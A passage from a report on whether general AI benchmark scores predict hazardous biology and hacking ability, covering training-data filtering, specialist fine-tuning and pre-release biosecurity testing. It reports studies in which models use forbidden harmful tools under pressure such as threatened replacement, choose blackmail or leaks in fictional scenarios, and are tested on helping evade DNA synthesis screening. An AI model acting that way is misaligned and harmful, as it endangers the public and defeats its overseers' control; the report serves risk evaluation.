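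Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method assumes that a single number can capture a model's abilities, which they acknowledge is false, but its predictions still explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

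The errors in those predictions show some specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on it. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. If a company's models can differ from predictions in this way in coding, they could also do so in a hazardous field, whether or not the company intends it.

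Greg Burnham searched for such patterns more systematically in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, using principal component analysis. The first component explained about half of the variation in scores, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. The second was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, which is why the title mentions "Claudiness".

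A median correlation of 0.73 would normally go with a first component that explains about three quarters of the variance, not half. The two figures come from different data. Burnham used only benchmarks created since 2023 and filled in missing scores with estimates based on similar models. Newer benchmarks tend to cover a narrower range of models, which lowers correlations.

It is still unclear whether the general factor is weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) grouped models by period and analysed their scores on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. The later group has just four models, so the first component would have to explain at least a third of the variation even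 if the benchmarks were unrelated, which makes the 64% hard to interpret. Krakauer treats such results as provisional. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks.

These studies provide little evidence about particular hazardous subjects. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide more in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, which uses answers from 4,272 models to estimate each model's general ability and its ability in 56 MMLU subjects. The models' general ranking had a correlation of 0.981 with their rankings in both virology and computer security. The correlation was only 0.442 for college mathematics.

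Three features of the study make the virology figure look more impressive than it is. About 98% of the 4,272 models were variants that outside developers had made from a small number of originals, so the models are far from independent. The statistical method pulls each subject's ranking towards the general one, on the reasonable assumption that the subjects have a lot in common. It also gave no weight to 2,589 of the 13,232 questions, which were especially common in virology and a few other subjects. Models answered only 17.1% of these correctly, which is worse than guessing, and more capable models did slightly worse on them than weaker ones. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys.

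MMLU's virology questions probably add little information to a general score. They are exam questions, and models that do well on other exams also do well on this one. To have any incremental validity, a specialist test has to cover something that exams leave out, such as how to rescue a failing experiment.

### Measuring what models tend to do

General ability predicts harmful behaviour much less reliably. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tests whether models would use dangerous means if they had them. Its 5,874 scenarios cover hacking, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies itself or gathers resources without permission. In each scenario, the model has a task and two tools for completing it, one of which the instructions forbid as harmful. The permitted tool always returns an error. The model then receives up to twelve increasingly urgent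 messages about pressures such as a deadline, financial losses or its own replacement.

The tools are simulated, so a model can choose to do something dangerous without having the skill to do it, which separates propensity from capability. The main score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point. It ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers asked the models directly whether they could use the forbidden tools, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time.

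Sehwag and colleagues compared these results with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Across twelve models, the correlation between rating and safety was about 0.10, and they conclude that general capability is largely separate from propensity. But with only twelve models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.64, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction is still possible. The contrast between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is more persuasive, because both were among the leading models of their time, yet one used the forbidden tools more than seven times as often as the other.

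Models' propensity scores also depend heavily on the scenario's wording. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings about their consequences, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A correlation between propensity scores and general ability might therefore change if the scenarios did.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how misleading correlations across a small sample of models can be. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell harmless records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Another, AgentHarm, tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks. Across seven models, the ability to recognise harmless records on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which looked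 like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Their estimates of the link with general ability also changed as the sample grew. They measured general knowledge by combining MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and compared it with two kinds of safe behaviour. The first was avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios where a model had a motive for them. Its correlation with general knowledge was −0.44 across 21 models, meaning that more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, but only −0.16 across 40. The second was refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks, and its correlation rose from 0.08 across 21 models to 0.34 across 41. Both changes could be due to chance. At most, these results suggest that general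 knowledge is a weak and unstable guide to both behaviours.

Differences between companies were easier to see. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in models' ranks for blackmail and leaking, and more than half for jailbreaks. Among individual models, Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaks in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. The variation between developers fits the idea that behaviour depends on how a company trains its models, but the researchers had only a few models from each company and do not claim to have shown a cause.

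A single safety score also does not seem enough to summarise a model's behaviour. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for common factors in eight safety benchmarks across 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly, while three factors explained 77%. One of the three was strictness in refusing requests, another was truthfulness, and the two were almost unrelated. Models that scored well for refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Averaging such benchmarks would obscure which models are strict and which are lax.

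### Why correlation cannot show cause

Even a perfect correlation between general ability and hazardous knowledge would not show why the two rise together. Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things.

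If a developer had a budget that grew every year and always spent part of it on mathematics problems and part on biology papers, each new model would be better at both subjects, even if training on one did nothing for the other. The correlation between the models' mathematics and biology scores would be close to 1, and only the growing budget would have caused it. The correlation would disappear as soon as the developer stopped buying biology papers.

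If general capability and hazardous knowledge are inherently linked, a company could hardly build a strong general model that was ignorant of dangerous biology, and a general test would reliably detect the hazard. If the correlation instead depends on how developers currently build models, a general test will work only while they keep those practices.

Burnham considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models of that period were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The WMDP results could be evidence against it, because those scores rose with general ability even though developers have little commercial reason to teach models about biological weapons. But much of WMDP is close to ordinary biology, which models may have learned from the same training text as everything else. Krakauer argues more broadly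 that general factors could arise from shared training data, or because later models are better, without any single ability behind the scores.

Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Number of parameters accounted for about half of the variation between models on that factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is mainly a stand-in for size. However, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something else also connected them, perhaps the amount or quality of the training text.

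Statistical adjustments of this kind can remove only the influences that researchers have measured. Kearns says that the data give no rigorous basis for a causal claim and recommends experiments that intervene on a model directly. O'Brien and colleagues ran one such experiment by filtering biology out of their models' training text.

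## Experiments that separate a hazard from general ability

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could learn everything except dangerous biology. They trained filtered and unfiltered models with the same design and the same amount of text, so the filter is the most likely reason for any large difference in their scores.

### Filtering biology out of the training text

Each model first read 500 billion tokens of web pages, then 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included scientific papers and worked instructions. The researchers filtered both sets of text with a two-step procedure:

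1. A language model extracted technical terms from papers on hazardous topics in biology, giving a list of 6,178 terms. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set, as about 92% of documents did.
2. A smaller model, trained on labelled examples, read the remaining documents and judged whether each concerned a hazardous topic or just ordinary biology.

The whole procedure used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

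A strict version of the filter skipped the second step and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. That removed 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the later mixture. A milder version treated the web pages the same way but used both steps on the later mixture, where it removed about 5%. The strict version must have discarded a lot of harmless text. In one test on labelled documents, the word list flagged 98% of those on hazardous topics, but more than half of the documents it flagged were on other topics.

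To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers used biology questions from WMDP, leaving out many that a model could answer from the wording alone. In one version, the model saw four options and chose one. In the other, it saw only the question, and the researchers checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

Besides MMLU, the researchers used three other general tests. PIQA covers everyday physical common sense, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose the most plausible continuation of a description.

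| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

With the strict filter, the average of the two biology scores fell by almost 10 points, two thirds of the model's lead over guessing. The average of the four general scores fell by half a point. MMLU fell the most, by 1.7 points, and part of that may be due to the missing biology, since four of its 57 subjects are virology, medical genomics and two levels of biology. The line fitted earlier to Li and colleagues' three models predicts that a 1.7-point fall in MMLU would come with a fall of only about one point in hazardous biology. Nearly all of the loss in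 biology is therefore in the residual, e.

The biology tests had 868 and 1,076 questions, enough to make luck an unlikely explanation for the drop but too few to show which filter worked better. The general scores are also noisier than they look. There is no obvious reason why training on less text about viruses should make a model seven points better at predicting the last word of a passage, so the LAMBADA gain probably reflects chance differences between training runs or the documents that replaced the discarded ones.

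### Ignorance and suppression

A model can also do badly on a specialist test because its developer has suppressed the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which leaves the training text unchanged but scrambles the model's internal processing of chosen topics after training. The two methods looked about equally effective on the ordinary biology tests.

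A short period of further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked knowledge of those threats. They still scored below the unfiltered model even after training on about 300 million tokens of text about the hazardous topics.

When a model scores high on a general test but low on a hazard test, which score is misleading depends on whether the model was filtered or suppressed. The high general score is a false alarm if the model was filtered. If the hazardous knowledge was only suppressed, the model still has it, so the general score is a correct warning and the hazard score is misleading unless the testers also try to recover what the developer hid.

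Filtering removed facts from the models but left their ability to read about those facts intact. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, asking for ones that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did poorly from memory but well when the abstract was in the prompt. A filtered model with a search engine is closer to the second situation, so whether it counts as a false alarm depends partly on its tools. The researchers reply that anyone who can find such information by searching could do so without a model, which limits how much help the model adds. That is less reassuring for a strong model that can find and combine dozens of papers than for one that answers a question about a single abstract.

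Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suspect that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a few documents, but can be rude or obliging without having learned anything in particular.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

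Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried something similar on a model several hundred times larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, has nearly three trillion parameters and is open-weight, so anyone can download and modify it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to exploit software flaws rising steadily during the later stages of training. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training text and security tasks in its reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

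Moonshot then ran an internal test that requires a model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

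AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) repeats the company's statement that the model retained general coding skills. But Maier's account of the comparison gives no general score for the version trained without the cuts, so the size of any loss of general ability is unknown. The nearest substitute is the comparison with Kimi K3 in Park's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch. The last column below converts the scores into odds (successes per failure), because a ten-point gain is harder near the top of a scale than in the middle. The conversion treats every score as a share of tasks completed.

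| Moonshot's internal test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long programming tasks | 55.95 | 61.2 | 1.2 |
| Financial modelling | 50.4 | 57.6 | 1.3 |
| Financial research | 58.8 | 70.4 | 1.7 |
| Business operations | 8.9 | 37.0 | 6.0 |
| Exploiting software flaws | 33.3 | 81.0 | 8.5 |

K3.1 Pro's general scores rose, and its hacking score rose far more, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material. The programming score rose by five points, while the hacking score rose by 48. The business score rose almost as much as the hacking score, which suggests that the programming test was poor at detecting general progress as well as progress in hacking.

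The choice of general test would also have affected any warning about K3.1 Pro. The model was among the leaders on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, where Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it was far behind on HLE-Diamond, a set of hard questions that models answer without tools, where Park lists it at 39.4, against 65.8 for GPT-6 Astra.

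Removing the security material reduced the gain in the hacking score by only about a sixth, from 57 points to 48. Perhaps some of the material got past the filter, or perhaps writing an exploit draws mostly on skills that any good programmer has, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. If the second explanation is right, hacking depends more on general ability than knowledge of viruses does, and a developer cannot remove much hacking ability without damaging the product. Moonshot also removed the material only from later training, so the model kept whatever the original model had learned about security.

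Outside testing suggests that a substantial hazard remained in K3.1 Pro despite the filtering. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on three simulated computer networks, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did about as well as a leading closed model from June. A high general score would therefore have correctly indicated that K3.1 Pro was hazardous.

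Kimi K3 may have been a better example of a false alarm. When British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* contrasts this result with K3's strong general scores and offers an explanation. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude. If that is true, the answers would have taught K3 a lot about programming but little about attacks, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests. Any gap between K3's general and hacking abilities did not last, since Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from the same starting model about three months later.

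### Adding expertise to an ordinary model

General tests miss hazards in the opposite case, when a developer makes a model much better in one field but its general scores stay the same. The Foundation-Sec models, which Cisco built to help people defend computer systems, are a well-documented example. Cisco started with Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's general eight-billion-parameter model, and continued its training on eight billion tokens about cybersecurity. It later trained the model to reason before answering.

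*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how a security model performed on ten security benchmarks and ten general ones. On a multiple-choice test about cyber threats, it scored 69.1%, compared with 69.2% for a general Llama model with about nine times as many parameters. On another test, in which a model reads the description of a software flaw and names the type of weakness, it scored 75.3%, the highest in a comparison that included OpenAI's GPT-5 family. On most of the general benchmarks the report highlights, such as mathematics and programming, it did about as well as Meta's instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B. The main exception was a test of how well a model responds to users' requests, where it did much better.

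Training compute would have been even less informative than the general scores. Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the usual estimate the extra eight billion increased total compute by about 0.05%. The later stages of training added more, but a regulator using a compute threshold would have had no reason to treat the two models differently.

These benchmarks show that a large positive residual is possible, at least on narrow tasks that resemble the training material. They do not show that Foundation-Sec is dangerous, because they measure security knowledge, such as naming the type of weakness in a program. Defenders do this routinely, and it is very different from breaking into a program. Cisco also included mathematics, programming and conversation in its later training, which probably helped keep the general scores steady. Without such a mixture, specialised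 training can lower a model's general score while raising its specialist score.

A higher specialist score after specialised training may not reflect new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained some of their filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting their scores on hazardous questions to fall, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. Yang and colleagues partly guarded against a related problem, memorisation, by repeating the test of software weaknesses on more recent flaws that the model had not seen. The model scored 70.4%, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

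Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to add dangerous abilities to it. Anyone who downloaded the model would be able to train it further, so OpenAI wanted to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of training versions of the model to be as strong as possible in biology and in hacking. Both versions still performed worse than o3, a stronger general model that OpenAI had already placed below its high-risk threshold. In biology, the altered model was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models of the time.

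This supports the view that general ability limits how far specialised training can go. The researchers had expertise, computing power and a strong motive to succeed, yet a better general model still outperformed their specialised ones. Foundation-Sec's success against larger models came on single-step tasks, such as matching a description to a category, so it is weaker counterevidence than it seems. A long attack or a laboratory project requires planning and recovery from mistakes, which a model cannot learn from a few extra textbooks.

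The result has two limits. First, it shows what one team achieved with 2025 methods, so, like any attempt at elicitation, it gives only a lower bound. Second, Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous the altered model could become, not whether a general test would have detected the change. An attacker might raise a model's hazard score by 20 points, and the model might still score below o3 on hazard and show no change in its general score.

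### Models that cannot take a general test

Biological sequence models have no general score, G, to compare with their specialist scores, so they have no residual. They learn from strings of DNA letters or protein building blocks by predicting missing or upcoming parts, much as language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations and to design new molecules.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) describe Evo 2, one of the largest models trained on DNA, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The model has 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. To make misuse harder, the developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. As they intended, Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations affect the proteins of viruses that infect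 people, but it remained good at similar tasks elsewhere in biology.

Leaving a category of virus out of Evo 2's training data is the same kind of experiment as O'Brien and colleagues' filtering. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tried to reverse the omission by training a version of the model further on the missing viruses. It became better at predicting the sequences of related viruses that it had not seen. On a task about recognising mutations that help one such virus evade immunity, it scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model recovered some ability, but that ability was weak and far from enough to design anything dangerous.

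Sequence models can already design working genomes for harmless viruses. King, Driscoll and colleagues used Evo models to propose new versions of a virus that infects only bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory (*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, 2025). A skilled team chose the target, selected among the designs and did the experiments, so the models extended what experts could do rather than replacing them.

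Training compute can at least be calculated for these models. By the usual estimate, training Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 45 times Evo 2's total. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Evo 2 would have exceeded. That threshold could catch such models only because the order's drafters had already decided that biology needed its own rule, so it was no longer a content-neutral measure.

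### Which error is easier to make

A general test tends to produce false alarms when hazardous knowledge is removed from a model and to miss hazards when it is added, but the same experiment can illustrate both errors. Suppose a regulator tests O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model first and the unfiltered one a month later. The hazardous biology score rises by about ten points and the general score by half a point, so the general test detects the addition no better than it detected the removal.

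Whether a model counts as an outlier depends on how other developers train their models. Most models are trained on ordinary text about viruses, so the unfiltered model sits near the line that relates hazard scores to general scores, and the filtered model falls well below it. If every major developer filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, the line would move down. A company that didn't filter would then have a model far above the line, and a general test with a threshold set for filtered models would miss it. Wider use of filtering could therefore make general scores a worse guide to biological hazards, while making most models safer.

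Removing knowledge and adding it also involve different practical obstacles. A developer who removes knowledge by filtering has to plan for it before training begins. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about five days to train on 128 high-end chips, and their computing contract for the project came to $476,000, for models far smaller than the leading ones. Adding knowledge requires only a downloaded model, a good collection of text and much less computing. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the text would be the hardest part to obtain, because assembling a dangerous collection would require real expertise.

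A company that has removed hazardous knowledge from a model will usually want to say so, as Moonshot did, and testers can check the claim. But a person who has secretly trained a downloaded model to help with an attack will not submit it for testing, and no test before release, general or specialised, can measure that model directly. Evaluators can only make that kind of alteration themselves, as OpenAI did, and measure its effect.

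Missing a hazard is also worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm leads to unnecessary testing or restrictions, which specialists can correct by looking more closely, but a missed hazard gives nobody a reason to look. Unfortunately, the stronger evidence is about false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment is carefully controlled, while the evidence on addition consists of a defensive product, an attempt that fell short of an existing model, and biological models whose specialised purpose is obvious.

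### From small models to frontier models

O'Brien and colleagues' models are much less capable than leading models. The unfiltered one scored 45% on MMLU, about half of what leading models achieve, and the researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions. Even without filtering, its lead over guessing was small. None of the models was trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, and the researchers tested them only with factual questions.

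Scale could weaken the effect of filtering. The word list missed about 2% of the hazardous documents in the researchers' test. Suppose a frontier developer applied the same filter to 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as much text as the web pages in the experiment, with the same share of hazardous text. The missed documents would contain 60% as much hazardous text as the experiment's unfiltered web pages. Larger models also learn more from each document. A filtered frontier model might therefore learn about as much dangerous biology as the small unfiltered model did, although it would still learn less than an unfiltered model of its own size.

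Reasoning could further weaken the effect of removing material. A strong model might work out a missing fact from ordinary biochemistry, or detect that the fact is missing and look it up, but a 6.9-billion-parameter model without tools can't do either. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this pattern, since it is a very large model and removing material made only a modest difference. But that experiment differed from the biology experiment in subject, training stage and kind of test, so the comparison can't show that size was the reason.

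However, a general test is not obviously better at detecting missing knowledge in a larger model. Virology makes up the same small share of MMLU whatever the model's size, so a frontier model could lose most of its knowledge of viruses and still score almost the same. The results from the small models are therefore better evidence that general tests are insensitive to a gap in one field than of how large a gap filtering would leave in a frontier model.

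Major developers also report altering training data deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues cite statements by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that mention filtering harmful material from training text. None of the companies gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. An outsider who sees only their models' general scores cannot tell how much hazardous knowledge remains after the filtering.

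## Specialist biology tests before a model's release

Some outsiders see more than a model's general scores. OpenAI has repeatedly given unreleased models to SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics. SecureBio's biologists run their own tests on the models with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, can be used to compare a general index with a set of expert-designed biology tests across two successive OpenAI models.

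### How virologists wrote the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model can troubleshoot experiments with viruses. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and the model has to identify the problem or choose the next step. A researcher whose experiment has failed may have to do the same from a photograph of cells. Much of the knowledge this takes is tacit, meaning that people learn it from colleagues and practice and seldom write it down.

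SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team built the test:

1. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research, partly at a conference. They had almost six years' experience on average, and 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work.
2. Other experts reviewed and edited each question. The review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities.
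3. Non-experts tried to answer the questions with the help of web searches, and the team removed the ones they could answer.

This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 without. They cover methods useful for beneficial research that could also help someone cause harm. The team excluded general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous.

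To find out how well people do, the team asked virologists which methods they knew best and gave each of them questions on those methods. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that the virologists could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%.

The virologists' low baseline may be due as much to strict marking as to gaps in their knowledge. In SecureBio's multiple-response format, a correct response has to include all the right answers from a list. If a question lists five statements and an expert judges each one correctly three times out of four, the expert will get all five right only about 24% of the time.

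SecureBio offers another explanation. Each answer key is the consensus of a few virologists, and individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Language models may be better at identifying it because they have read the advice of many specialists in papers, patents and online forums. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. If some of those keys are wrong, the test will penalise models that know more than the people who wrote it.

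Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the test. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered. By April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Only trials with people can show whether advice of this quality gets a beginner through a real experiment.

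### Shortcuts and the updated test

WMDP's public biology questions are much easier to answer correctly without knowing biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on them, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their own unfiltered model scored about 50%, only four points more than the longest-answer rule. The longest answer is probably right so often because question writers add qualifications to the correct option to make it indisputable.

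O'Brien and colleagues looked for questions with such clues by showing three other language models the answer options without the questions. They discarded the 405 questions that all three still answered correctly, leaving 868 of the original 1,273. Independent guessing would have produced only about 20 such questions. Nearly a third of WMDP's biology questions therefore seem to contain usable clues, and a model that exploits them well will look more knowledgeable about hazardous biology than it is.

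VCT's format prevents the simplest version of this trick, because choosing the longest option helps little when several options may be correct. Other clues could remain, for example if true statements tended to be longer or more cautious than false ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also gives results for an updated version, VCT-v2, which it describes as more resistant to shortcuts, but it does not list the changes.

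GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the original VCT and VCT-v2. A model that relied heavily on clues in the original questions should have scored lower on VCT-v2, so the similar scores suggest that those clues contributed little. This evidence would be weaker if the update had also made the questions easier, because that could have offset the loss of the clues.

Evaluators also differ in exactly which questions they use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different language model, describes a 279-question VCT in which 172 questions need images. It reports that experts scored 21.1% on the remaining text-only questions. In the Astra assessment's chart, the expert baseline for the full test is 21.6%. These differences are tiny compared with the 40-point gap between Astra and the experts, but they are a reason not to compare models' scores to the nearest point unless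 the same evaluator produced them.

### The assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026. The biologists reported preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but the biologists kept control of their methods. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment but does not accept funding that depends on the results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some exploratory biology tests that OpenAI ran itself.

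The biologists tested several variants of the same underlying model. Some had both refusals trained into the model and external filters called classifiers. Others had the classifiers switched off, and a "railfree" variant had neither safeguard. The railfree variant matters most for measuring ability because refusals cannot lower its score.

The biologists' assessment had four parts: question-and-answer tests of knowledge, agentic tests in which the model carries out long tasks with software, a test of which requests the model refuses, and open-ended conversations between the model and expert virologists.

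The knowledge tests included three others besides the two versions of VCT. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) applies VCT's approach to a few pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially dangerous if misused. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Graders check each written answer against a list of points that it must include or avoid.

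GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the median expert on all of these tests. Compared with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, it scored about three points higher on both versions of VCT and modestly higher on HPCT, but lower on MBCT and WCB. SecureBio concluded that the model was still highly capable, but that the mixed changes did not amount to a distinct improvement.

These scores leave out any question that a model refused. A model that refused 90% of the questions and answered 70% of the rest correctly would have a published score of 70%, although a user would get correct answers to only 7% of all the questions. Leaving out refusals makes sense when the aim is to measure ability, but two models' scores can then be based on different questions. In the April assessment, for example, Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on HPCT after refusing more than 90% of its questions.

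One of the agentic tests, ReproBAIT, requires a model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. The railfree variant's versions achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, so some outperformed the originals. The other agentic test measures whether a model could help someone evade the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The railfree variant scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant.

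### The general index and the biology tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Its *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 57 for that model at its highest setting. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher, or 62.

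| Measure | Change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (general) | Up 5 points, from 57 to 62 |
| Coding Agent Index (general) | No change |
| VCT and VCT-v2 | Up about 3 points, to about 61% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | Up modestly |
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | Down |
| Highly specialised biology (WCB) | Down |
| Evading DNA screening (railfree variants) | Down 3 points, from 72.8% to 69.8% |

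The Intelligence Index moved in the same direction as the virology and pathogen tests and in the opposite direction to the other three biology tests. The size of the VCT gain was also predictable from the index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on VCT, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 58%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on its index, which is about two thirds of a VCT point for each index point. At that rate, a further five index points should add a little over three VCT points, and the actual gain was about three.

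This prediction is rough. The VCT scores are rounded, and GPT-6 Astra's index score was 53 in September but 57 in the later figures, presumably because Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between. Still, the predicted and actual results are almost the same, so VCT added little to the Intelligence Index when comparing these two models.

The declines on MBCT and WCB are harder to interpret. In the GPT-5.5 assessment, SecureBio gave margins of error of 0.6 points or less for its four knowledge tests. But a score of 53% on WCB's 96 questions has a standard error of about five points from the choice of questions alone. The published margins must therefore cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same questions. They can show that a new model does worse on those questions, but they are much weaker evidence that it knows less specialised biology in general.

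Refusals could also explain part of the decline. If GPT-6 Astra refused some difficult questions that GPT-6.2 Astra attempted, the newer model's average would be lower even if it knew just as much.

### Whether specialist scores just follow general ability

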